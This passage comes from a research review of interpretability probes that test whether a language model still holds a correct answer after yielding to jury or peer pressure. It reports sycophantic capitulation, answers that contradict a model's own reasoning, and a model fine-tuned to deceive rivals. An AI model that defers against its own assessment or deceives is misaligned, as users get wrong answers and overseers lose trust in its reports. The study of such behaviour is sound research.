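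A common shift can carry D's activations past the midpoint towards A, or A's past the midpoint towards D, but not both. If all 12 pairs are equally common and every class has the same scatter, a common shift alone can't push the yield above 50%. Kumarappan and Mujoo's yields of 75.75% for the named jury and about 98% for the jury in tool output must then involve something else. The argument doesn't rule out a common shift as the only cause of the 44.00% yield for direct user assertion or the 35.75% yield for anonymous perspectives.

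The jury that argued for the correct answer in assistant turns had a 0% yield, which is somewhat reassuring because its prompts have the same format. But its arguments also push activations towards the correct centroid, which could hide a common shift that matters elsewhere.

### Estimating the shift and subtracting it

The simplest estimate of s is the average change over all 400 questions. This is reasonable because the targets are random, and the differences c_w − c_y cancel when every pair is equally common. A modest imbalance adds little error. If one letter were correct on 30.5% of questions and every answer switched to its target, the estimate in the example would be off by about 0.2 units, compared with a distance of 2.83 between neighbouring centroids.

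Subtracting the average change would give badly wrong results if the user always suggested the same letter. Suppose the target is always A, the other three letters are correct equally often, and every activation moves to A's centroid. The average change is then (2.67, 0). Subtracting it puts every activation at (−0.67, 0), which is closer to the correct answer's centroid than to A's, and the yield falls from 100% to 0%.

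Kumarappan and Mujoo computed the average change at layer 25 for a different experiment, but they don't report yields with it removed. When they subtracted four times this change from the pressured activations, the probability of the wrong target fell by 32.5 percentage points. So a common shift may affect the answer. It could include a general signal that others have agreed, which later layers use. But subtracting such a large change might also lower the probability just by disrupting the model.

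A safer estimate would come from a neutral context of equal length, such as three named models discussing the topic without favouring any option. The correction is the average activation in that context minus the average clean activation. The score then keeps any effect of the arguments themselves. Length matters because activation probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Kumarappan and Mujoo's length control can't serve as the neutral context because it pads the user's message by repeating the claim that the wrong letter is the answer and the correct one is not, which adds pressure.

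Recentring has precedents outside language. *NEO* (2025) splits the effect of corrupting a classifier's inputs in almost the same way, separating the movement of the overall mean from what remains for each class. It finds that recentring makes the corrupted embeddings more similar to the originals.

Recentring works only if the directions that separate the classes stay the same. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this for a truth probe trained on plain statements. When they placed new statements inside a chat template, the probe at layer 56 of Llama-3.3-70B still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUC of 0.92, compared with about 0.98 in its original format. They concluded that only the offset had changed, so they report differences between groups of statements rather than raw scores. At layers 24 to 30, though,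 the AUC on the same test fell to chance, which recentring could not fix.

Other results are also mixed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on bare statements had largely different directions from probes trained with an instruction to judge correctness, and the bare-statement probes transferred unevenly. *Legible Failures* (2026), however, describes a frozen probe for mistakes in tracking which item belongs to which entity. The probe detected these mistakes better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested, even with new vocabulary or unfamiliar distracting text, and in five of the six when two such changes were combined.

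### Text that should make no difference

Even a neutral context may change a probe's score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied how a preceding premise changes the score a truth probe gives to a hypothesis. In one example, the premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis is an answer to when New York has its shortest days. They used Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are now old.

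One experiment compared the effect of each real premise on the probe's score with the effects of an unrelated premise and of random characters. For probes trained without premises, irrelevant text often moved the score about as much as the real premise did. For a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B and school science questions, the ratio of the irrelevant text's effect to the real premise's effect was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. Training the probe with real premises included lowered these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, respectively.

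The probe trained without premises still responded to them in the expected direction. It gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.78 when the premises supported them and 0.24 when the premises contradicted them.

Subtracting an average probably wouldn't remove the irrelevant effects. Schouten and colleagues score each hypothesis by comparing a version that labels it correct with one that labels it incorrect, so a shift common to both versions already largely cancels. The remaining effects must differ between hypotheses or between the two versions. This suggests including neutral contexts in CleanLDA's calibration set, in addition to subtracting their average effect, so that the within-class covariance reflects the variation they cause.

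### Changing only the asserted letter

Another option is to subtract out the shift caused by the context. If the same question appears twice with the same jury template but different targets, both activations contain the common shift, so it cancels in their difference. Kumarappan and Mujoo may already have most of the data for this. They redrew the targets twice for the named jury and the jury in assistant turns, so about eight in nine questions should have at least two different targets. The jury's explanations also differ between the runs, but they are part of how the jury asserts each letter.

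*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies a similar idea to lie detection. In many earlier datasets, the system prompt alone reveals whether an answer is true. This paper instead places both true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the prompt.

Reporting yield separately for each pair of correct letter and target would also help. The common shift in the example gives a yield of 100% for two pairs and 0% for the other ten, whereas real adoption of the target should appear in all of them. With 400 questions, each pair has about 33, so yields near 75% have a standard error of seven or eight points, which is small enough to detect a pattern as uneven as the example's. Kumarappan and Mujoo don't publish yields by letter.

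The answer-specific part has an ambiguity of its own. The named-jury prompt asserts the wrong letter four times, and an activation might carry a trace of a letter that has just appeared, whether or not the model accepts it. The obvious control is a prompt that mentions the letter without endorsing it, for example by remarking that option A is the shortest. (Instructing the model to answer A is a different control, since it asks for the letter.)

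Kumarappan and Mujoo's variations on the consensus line come close to testing a bare mention. After three anonymous perspectives, the yield was 40.25% with the line "Another AI model said the answer is X", 82.25% with "3 out of 3 sources say the answer is X", and 35.75% without any such line. Both lines name the letter once in the same place, so a mention alone can't explain the 42-point difference between them, though it could account for a few points of the increase over having no such line.

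The effect of mentioning an answer letter is harder to rule out when comparing a user with a jury, because the direct user assertion names both the wrong letter and the correct one, which it denies, while the jury's template names only the wrong letter.

### Rejecting unfamiliar activations

Yield compares two distances, so it classifies an activation even when the activation is far from both centroids. Reporting the distance to the nearest centroid would reveal these cases. If the classes are Gaussian and the software whitens the activations correctly, the squared distance from an activation to its own centroid follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Only 1% of clean activations would then lie more than about 3.4 units from their own centroid.

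Based on the clean margins, some centroids are more than 19 units apart. An activation halfway between two of these would be at least 9.5 units from each, well outside both classes, but CleanLDA would still assign it to one of them. If the unsuffixed activations did land near the middle of the centroids, a simple cut-off on distance would have rejected nearly all of them. The cut-off should come from clean questions that the LDA was not fitted on.

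Distance within the three discriminant dimensions isn't enough to recognise unfamiliar inputs, however. A long argument could move an activation far along directions unrelated to the letters and leave its three discriminant coordinates looking normal. The part of the activation that LDA drops may therefore be the most useful for recognising such inputs.

Detecting that means measuring distance in all 4,096 dimensions, which requires a regularised covariance. A cut-off based on bare questions might reject every pressured prompt just for being longer, so a cut-off based on neutral contexts would be more informative.

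Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third class, "neither", to a truth probe so that it can reject statements. They argue that a probe with only two classes has to label every statement true or false. The "neither" class consists of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model is very unlikely to have learned anything about. For each class, they train a probe to separate it from the other two, then combine the three scores into probabilities. The probes search the whole statement, not only the last token, for the tokens that carry the signal.

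They then apply conformal prediction, a calibration method that returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. A set with several labels indicates uncertainty, and an empty set indicates that the input is too unusual for any class.

Across 16 open models and three datasets, two-class probes often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false, even with conformal prediction added. The three-class probe was more accurate and transferred better between datasets. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth is not the same as evidence of falsehood.

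A "neither" class and an empty set solve different problems. The class recognises inputs that resemble its training examples, which here are statements about invented things. For CleanLDA, it could be trained on prompts after which the model isn't about to give a letter. The empty set is better suited to pressured prompts, but the conformal guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same population as the calibration inputs, and pressure breaks this assumption. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad didn't test multi-turn conversations or changes of context.

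### When a direction changes its meaning

Suppose the four classes in the example stay separate but exchange places, A with B and C with D. All 12 pairs now count as yields, and the yield is the same for every pair. Recentring changes nothing because the overall mean hasn't moved, and no activation looks unfamiliar because each still lies exactly on a centroid. Checking whether the target is the nearest of the four centroids does reveal the exchange, since this is true for only 4 of the 12 pairs.

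Something like this can happen in real models. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues followed a factuality direction through conversations, mainly in Gemma-3-27B. They wrote yes/no questions for which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Some were generic ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?"), and others were about the topic of a particular conversation ("Do you experience qualia?"). They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the activation at the answer token.

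A logistic regression on the generic questions, asked with no earlier conversation, learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ is its score, a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the other, then

margin = Σ over questions q of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A negative margin means the probe tends to rate the non-factual answers as more factual than the factual ones. Because φ is linear and both answers follow the same conversation, a shift common to both cancels and cannot by itself make the margin negative.

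The first experiment used a prompt that declares "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples. The margin on new generic questions shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. An ethics direction also reversed. The model's own answers changed too, and its accuracy on generic questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe might therefore have been detecting the appropriate answer, which is normally also the factual one.

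To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on generic questions asked both normally and on opposite day, labelling the answers by the facts in both cases. They then applied this probe to two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but they presented the scripts to it as if it had.

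| Questions | Earlier conversation | Model's accuracy, % | Margin of the retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | 99.0 | Positive |
| Generic | Consciousness | 95.0 | Roughly preserved |
| Generic | Chakras | 95.0 | Roughly preserved |
| About consciousness | None | 86.4 | Positive |
| About consciousness | Consciousness | 36.4 | Negative |
| About chakras | None | 77.8 | Positive |
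| About chakras | Chakras | 0 | Negative |

The retrained probe still reversed on questions about the conversation's topic but not on generic questions, so a check with generic questions would have suggested that it was working. The results on generic questions may have been stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the probe did best on such questions, including inside these conversations. But the ordering of the results was the same at other layers where factuality was readable.

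The reversal also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and largely absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-14B showed the reversal in the opposite-day test, but it answered the consciousness questions too poorly to be used in the longer test. An unsupervised probing method did worse than the supervised probe and often scored below chance after a conversation, even on generic questions.

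Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. In these prompts, a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied it. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin for questions on its subject. One about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it more. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

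Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the representations follow whatever role the model is playing, rather than that its beliefs have changed. Their best evidence is probably the swings in the argument, which track the speaker while the content accumulates. They tested few conversations, though, and haven't established a mechanism.

The changes also affected attempts to control the model. Pushing activations along a related direction, read just before the answer, made the model favour "yes" on the chakra questions when there was no earlier conversation, but "no" after the chakras conversation. The effect on the consciousness questions was similar in both contexts.

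### Three readings of a reversal

When a probe's output reverses under pressure, the model's assessment of the answer may have changed, the model may be playing a different role, or the probe may no longer measure what its name suggests. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the evidence for each is different.

*Changed assessment.* Schouten and colleagues found signs that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) supports this reading with behavioural evidence. After group discussions, agents privately gave a final answer based on their knowledge and the discussion, and 58.8% of these answers were false. Because the agents might only have been summarising the group, they were then asked for their own view. They kept 86.4% of their false answers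 and returned to the truth in 9.1% of cases.

If a reversal depends on the role the model is playing, it should fade when the role changes. After the chakras conversation, Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin moved substantially back towards the facts but stayed negative. A critical review also gives the model reasons to reassess the claims, so this result doesn't cleanly separate a change of role from a change of assessment.

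Playing a role doesn't always reverse a truth probe. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B to be historical figures such as Darwin. The model identified as the character in every test, but the probe still scored claims the character would have believed, now known to be false, much like other false claims. Fine-tuning on in-character answers moved these claims only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples, which made the model broadly misaligned, moved false claims about historical atrocities 28% of the way.

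The two studies scored different text, which may explain part of their disagreement. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own yes or no. But rescoring the statements in the assistant's turn didn't significantly change Sturgeon and colleagues' results. Another explanation may be that a conversation in which the model has apparently defended a claim for several turns has a stronger effect than a description of a character.

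Probes can fall below chance without any pressure, as Cho and colleagues' did on a new dataset. Jayabahu shows how calibration labels can cause this. In his deception game, the true value and the answer the model should give are identical whenever the model talks to an ally, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be measuring either. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value on rival prompts. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the true value. However, that value also appeared in the system prompt, so the second probe may have been detecting a stored copy.

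Mixed training isn't a complete remedy. Lampinen and colleagues retrained a probe on data that separated factuality from appropriate behaviour on opposite day, but it still reversed in other conversations. Recovering the correct answer with a new probe also wouldn't show that the model still treats that answer as correct, because an activation can retain information about a question after the model's assessment has changed.

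The role reading fits the assistant turns in Kumarappan and Mujoo's jury well, because those turns present the wrong answer as the model's own earlier statement, much like the replayed conversations. But the yield was just as high when the same arguments came from a tool and the model had said nothing to support them, so the model's apparent commitment to the answer can't be the whole explanation.

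A more direct test would keep the jury's text and change only who speaks next. The model could answer the same question once as a participant in the discussion and once as an outside examiner, and each version would have a neutral discussion as its control. If the activation returned to the correct centroid only for the examiner, that would favour the role interpretation. If it stayed near the target for both speakers, it would be more likely that the model's assessment had changed, provided that the readout worked in both neutral controls.

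## Whether reading an answer letter can reveal a belief

Even if someone ran that test and the activation stayed near the target for both speakers, the result would be ambiguous. Kumarappan and Mujoo take their activation right after "The correct answer is (", where the model's next step is to write a letter. An activation near A's centroid could mean that the model judges A to be correct, or only that it is about to write A. Similarly, people who have decided to go along with a group know what they are about to say, whether or not they believe it.

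### The letter the model judges correct and the letter it will write

On clean questions, the 0.8 confidence filter ensures that the labelled letter in every calibration example is also the one the model is about to write. An LDA fitted to these labels could therefore be detecting either one. Kumarappan and Mujoo describe their probes as decoding which answer letter an activation encodes, which fits both possibilities.

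A small example shows how LDA might settle on one of them. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first following the letter the model judges correct and the second following the letter it is about to write. D's centroid is at (1, 1) and A's is at (−1, −1). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.25, with no correlation. The rule v ∝ W⁻¹δ then gives the second coordinate four times the weight of the first:

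v ∝ (1, 4)

If a model still judges D correct but is about to write A, its activation is at (1, −1). Its score is 1 − 4 = −3, which is on A's side of zero, so the question counts as a yield. If the two variances were swapped, the score would be +3 and the same model would count as holding out. Both versions misclassify about 1% of clean examples, so a test on clean questions can't show which one we have.

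The signal for the planned letter probably varies less than the other signal in a late layer, one step before the model writes the letter. This is a guess about Llama, since nobody has measured those variances.

The calibration set would need examples in which the model writes a letter it does not judge correct, which is roughly what Lampinen and colleagues added with their opposite-day prompts. More clean questions wouldn't help, even if the model got them wrong. Those errors would separate the true answer from the model's answer, but a model under no pressure presumably still writes the letter it judges correct.

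### An instructed answer as a positive control

Ni and Zou also began by reading the answer letter, and they tested the method on a case with a known result. A coordinator told the agent which letter to report regardless of its own answer, so the reported letter differed by design from the agent's own. If the readout could detect a private answer, it should have ranked the agent's own letter first. At a layer they had chosen in advance, it did so in 0 of 1,000 cases.

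Under peer pressure, the readout ranked the original letter first for about 6% of the agents that gave in. In the control, it succeeded in none of 1,000 attempts, which puts its detection rate there below about 0.4%. A readout that insensitive could give a low figure whether or not the peers had persuaded anyone, so its failure to find the old answer in the other 94% is not good evidence of persuasion. Ni and Zou report the letter study as a negative result.

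A milder explanation of the zero is that an agent told what to report may not work out its own answer, leaving little for the readout to find. The control would then be weaker evidence about the readout's sensitivity, but the readout would still have no demonstrated ability to detect a private answer.

Kumarappan and Mujoo report no such condition. Adding it would require only one more set of prompts, which would tell the model to report the wrong target whatever it thinks and end with the usual suffix. A CleanLDA yield near 100% would suggest that the readout follows the planned letter. If the model wrote the target but the yield was near zero, that would be strong evidence that the readout follows something else, and it would make the high yields under jury pressure much more interesting.

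### Reading a fact that nobody states

After the letter readout failed, Ni and Zou looked for something the answer depends on but the model isn't about to write. In one example, the agent must name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. This takes two steps, or hops, from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Spain, the bridge between them, appears nowhere in the transcript. Scripted peers then all answer Rome, which would be right if the church were in Italy. If the agent switches to Rome, its activation may or may not still represent Spain. A readout can distinguish the premise from the planned output because the premise is a country and the output is a city.

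Most of the items come from TwoHopFact, a collection of 45,595 such statements. Ni and Zou used only facts that a model showed it knew by completing each hop and the combined statement correctly. This left 3% to 9% of the collection, depending on the model. The agent first answers alone and continues only if it is correct. In the next round it sees its earlier answer, the same wrong answer from three peers, and a request to complete the statement again.

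Ni and Zou fixed the layers, the categories of fact and the hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. They disclose that their rules for choosing layers changed from model to model, and that Qwen3.6-27B would have failed the original version of one check.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is not well suited to finding Spain in a middle layer, because it applies the model's final step as if all layers used the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models.

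A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Write h(ℓ, t) for the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and token position t. The lens for that layer is

Jₗ = the average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

taken over 1,000 ordinary prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix and then applies the model's usual last step:

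token probabilities = softmax(U · norm(Jₗ h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and U is the matrix that turns the last vector into a score for each token. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

The average includes later positions, so a word can score highly without being the next token. Averaging over many prompts also removes effects specific to one context, leaving the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

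In one test, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, and when Gurnee and colleagues swapped its direction for that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, swaps like this made the matching new answer rank first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

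The lens also shows why the depth of a readout matters. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top reading across a range of layers, but in the final layers the top reading switched to the rest of the word. A readout taken late enough therefore mostly reflects the next token. It is unknown whether layer 25 of Llama's 32 is that late.

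A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings, but swapping it for "French" left the continuation in fluent Spanish. The same swap did change the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in. The lens's vocabulary is also limited because each direction belongs to a single token. Ni and Zou work around this by looking for the first token of each main word in an entity's name.

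### What agents that gave in still represented

For each agent that gave in, Ni and Zou checked whether the original bridge was among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They then subtracted the same measure for a control entity, which came from another fact, and averaged the result over the layers they had chosen. A score of 1 would mean that the bridge was always in the top 100 and the control never was.

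| Model | Agents that gave in, % | Bridge score, Jacobian lens | Bridge score, logit lens | Gave in with earlier answer hidden, % | Bridge score with it hidden, Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71 | 0.25 |

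In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the peers' answer still clearly represented the premise of their original answer. Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters. The very high score for Qwen3.5-4B is based on only 54 agents, because that model seldom switched when it could see its earlier answer.

That visible answer is a possible confound, since a model can recover Spain from the word "Madrid". Ni and Zou therefore repeated the round with the agent's earlier answer replaced by "(answer submitted)". All four models now represented the bridge, and Llama's score rose from 0.03 to 0.25. The rise doesn't come from Llama giving in on different questions, because it was 0.23 on the questions where Llama gave in both times. Agents that hadn't answered before the peers spoke also represented the bridge, with scores from 0.21 to 0.50, so a model can apparently work out the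 bridge from the question alone.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also the main model in *Not Just RLHF*. In the named-jury prompt, the model hasn't yet answered when it reads the jury's arguments, so the closest match in *Silent Dissent* is the condition with no earlier answer, where Llama scored 0.39. Llama may still have worked out parts of the correct answer on many of the questions that Kumarappan and Mujoo count as yields, though this extrapolates from facts about places to questions about history and philosophy.

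The size of the effect depends on the cut-off. When Ni and Zou counted only the top 10 tokens, the score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.00 for the other three models. With the top 500, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.70. When they dropped the cut-off and compared ranks directly, the bridge ranked higher than the control in every model, and in Gemma and the larger Qwen model the logit lens showed this about as well as the Jacobian lens. So the premise is detectable in all four models, though often only weakly.

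The form of the attack also affected how many agents gave in. The share was 0% to 24% when the peers named the correct bridge and got only the second hop wrong, and 8% to 97% when they asserted a wrong bridge.

Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate without scripted peers. Only Llama produced enough agents (29) that gave in on facts the model knew, and their bridge score was 0.20. In all four models, a vote over stated answers after the first round of debate was at least as accurate as a vote over the answers read from activations.

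### Representing a premise without believing it

Ni and Zou say plainly that their readout does not show that an agent believes the original premise. One reason for caution is that agents that gave in represented the peers' bridge too. Its score was 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 in Gemma and 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B, and close to zero in agents that had only heard a peer mention the wrong answer. If representing a premise were the same as believing it, these agents would on average hold two incompatible beliefs about one question. (Whether a single agent represents both at once is untested.)

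A model may also compute the bridge just by reading the question. Someone who has agreed to say "Rome" will probably still think of Spain on hearing "Sagrada Familia". The hidden-answer results fit this account well, since they show that the question alone is enough to produce the premise.

A low score is even harder to interpret. Ni and Zou also ran the instructed condition on two-hop questions, with a coordinator requiring every agent to state the peers' answer whatever it believed. Almost all the agents complied. The original bridge then scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the agents answered alone. An instruction to say something gives an agent no reason to change its mind, so Ni and Zou conclude that a near-zero reading is not evidence that an agent has abandoned its premise. A positive reading is still informative,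 but the measure has a milder form of the weakness that ended the letter study.

Ni and Zou also tested whether the premise could still affect the answer. Adding the original bridge's direction to agents that had given in made the original answer the most likely continuation in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Adding an unrelated bridge's direction did so in 8% and 9%, respectively. The original bridge had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. The two Qwen figures are probably somewhat too high, because they picked the best strength after seeing the results.

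### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use by the model. Each is a matter of degree, and none is sufficient alone.

Accuracy means that the readings should mostly be true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. CleanLDA appears to meet this criterion, since its yield was 0% for the jury that argued for the correct answer in assistant turns, although that test reused the calibration questions.

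But a probe can easily be accurate for the wrong reason. Test sets need well-settled facts, and on such facts truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2025) examined probes that seemed to detect true statements. Their accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". With an answer letter, the model's judgement coincides with its planned output, and adding negations to clean questions would not separate the two.

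Coherence requires that a reading stay the same when a sentence is rephrased and that readings fit together logically, so a model that strongly believes a claim should also strongly disbelieve its negation. This criterion is difficult to apply to CleanLDA because its classes are answer letters rather than claims. The letter D stands for "a good will" in the Kant question and for something unrelated in the next. The readout also cannot represent "A or D" or "none of these".

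Part of coherence can still be tested. If someone shuffled the options so that "a good will" became option B, the activation should move to B's centroid, and the same jury arguments should make the model yield on the same questions. Kumarappan and Mujoo don't report such a test. Passing it would show that the letter represents a stable choice of content. It wouldn't distinguish judgement from output, because a planned answer would also change to the new letter.

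CleanLDA has a mixed record on uniformity, meaning that the same decoding method works across subjects. Its yields on STEM and humanities questions were almost equal, though the fits may have been different. But the readout needs a multiple-choice question and a forced letter, the same centroids failed at the start of the reply, and the refitted version got worse when the calibration set grew to include more subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a direction that flips with the subject matter counts as a different decoding method. By that standard, reversals after long conversations, like those Lampinen and colleagues found, would also violate uniformity.

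The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as a belief when it produces text. The planned letter meets this criterion in a trivial sense, because it determines the next token. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceptive model as much as an honest one, even though the two behave differently. So when a model switches from informing to deceiving, a belief should stay the same while the planned letter changes. The instructed-answer control is a simple version of this test. Interventions such as activation patching can show that a layer affects the letter, but that evidence alone doesn't establish whether the layer holds a judgement or a plan.

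The criteria also don't settle whether a judgement that changes under pressure is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model may revise its beliefs within a conversation as it learns something new, and they leave open how stable a belief has to be. A judgement that three jurors can overturn might therefore still be a belief, though one the model gives up easily.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to linear probes for truth. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports the use criterion. Coherence was only moderate. When the training data were diverse, the truth directions agreed across domains, which met the uniformity criterion. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results fit some standard accounts of belief, including minimal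 functionalism, which roughly defines a belief by the role it plays.

This is fairly encouraging for reading beliefs with linear methods in general, but less so for CleanLDA, whose labels are letters. The uniformity result also contrasts with that of Kumarappan and Mujoo, who found that a more varied calibration set made the readout worse. The difference may come from what the two methods read, or from LDA performing poorly on small samples.

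### Truth signals in attention heads

Mendozza and Søgaard got their most encouraging results from single attention heads. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and each head moves its own selection of information between token positions. The residual stream mixes the outputs of all the heads with other information, so a signal that is clear in one head may be hard to isolate in the residual stream.

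Some studies of sycophancy also look for cases where a model's internal signal and its output disagree. Ni and Zou cite Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which found attention heads that still signal that a claim is wrong while the model endorses it. Such cases avoid the main ambiguity of the letter readout.

Not every informative attention head carries a truth signal. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a user politely doubts a correct answer. They trained probes to separate replies in which the model abandoned its answer from those in which it kept it. The probes' directions overlapped little with the truthfulness directions identified in earlier work, and the most influential heads attended heavily to the user's expression of doubt. The probes apparently detect deference, and a model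 can defer whether or not its assessment has changed.

Their results also show that a probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. In Gemma-3-4B, probes on the residual stream separated the two kinds of reply with up to 99.6% accuracy, and probes on the MLPs reached 97.3%. Without steering, 42.6% of answers were correct after the user's challenge. Steering with the MLP probes lowered that share to 39.6%, while steering with the residual-stream probes raised it to 46.9% and steering a small set of heads raised it to 53.6%.

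### If belief is whatever guides the answer

A functionalist could object that this draws too sharp a line between a belief and a planned answer. If a belief is whatever state guides what a system does, then a late-layer state that settles the answer is at least part of a belief, and the pressured model believes A for the moment. The objection has some merit. The jury prompt is a request for the model's answer, with no instruction to play along, and people normally take an answer in such a setting as evidence of what the speaker thinks. A model also has no later occasion to act on a private opinion unless someone asks again. On this view, a high LDA yield on suffixed prompts is evidence of belief, though hardly better evidence than the letter itself.

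Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this kind of view into a test that a model can fail. They presented 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. For every case they put 16 different requests to the model, including requests for a probability, a decision and a response to a bet. They then asked whether one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, could account for all the responses. For a yes-or-no decision j, the model they fitted was

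log-odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z)

where αⱼ and βⱼ depend on the decision but not on the case. They estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

This supports the functionalist's reply in one respect. Smolin and Wilder found that the beliefs they inferred changed as a model reasoned, so it can make sense to attribute different beliefs to different runs of the same model. Llama could then believe D after the clean prompt and A after the jury's arguments, without keeping a hidden belief in D.

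But the test covers much more than a single letter, because some value of z will fit any one response. To apply it to the jury prompts, one would give separate copies of the model the same jury text and ask each for something different, such as a probability for every option, a bet, or an explanation for a student. If all of these moved to A, it would be reasonable to say the model believed A, and the LDA yield would have been a fair early sign of that belief. If only the letter moved, the yield would have measured little more than an answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and old by current standards, might show no consistent pattern, in which case talking about its beliefs may not be useful.

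A model's written reasoning and final answer can disagree even within one reply. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared the two as a user challenged a model's answers over eight rounds. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still ended at the correct one in 50.7% of cases on a set of general-knowledge questions, and in 50.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With the reasoning mode turned off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. Written reasoning is also an output, and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

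Li and colleagues also checked which letter the model gave the highest probability immediately after the reasoning. In 84% of the cases where the reasoning was right and the final answer wrong, the correct letter was still the most likely at that point. A letter readout there would probably have recorded most of these replies as holding firm. By contrast, the readout that Ni and Zou tried never ranked an agent's own letter first when the agent had been told what to report. On a functionalist view, the model that Li and colleagues studied may have no single belief about the question in these cases, since its reasoning follows the correct option and its final answer follows the user.

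## What interventions add to the readout

CleanLDA and the other readouts show that an activation contains information about an answer, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the activation while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats the combination of reading and intervening as a stronger test than either alone. Kumarappan and Mujoo did both, and intervened on Llama's activations in three ways.

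### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Kumarappan and Mujoo used it on all 400 questions under the named jury, with the suffix:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the last-token activation at some layer.
2. Run the pressured prompt and record the probability of the correct letter.
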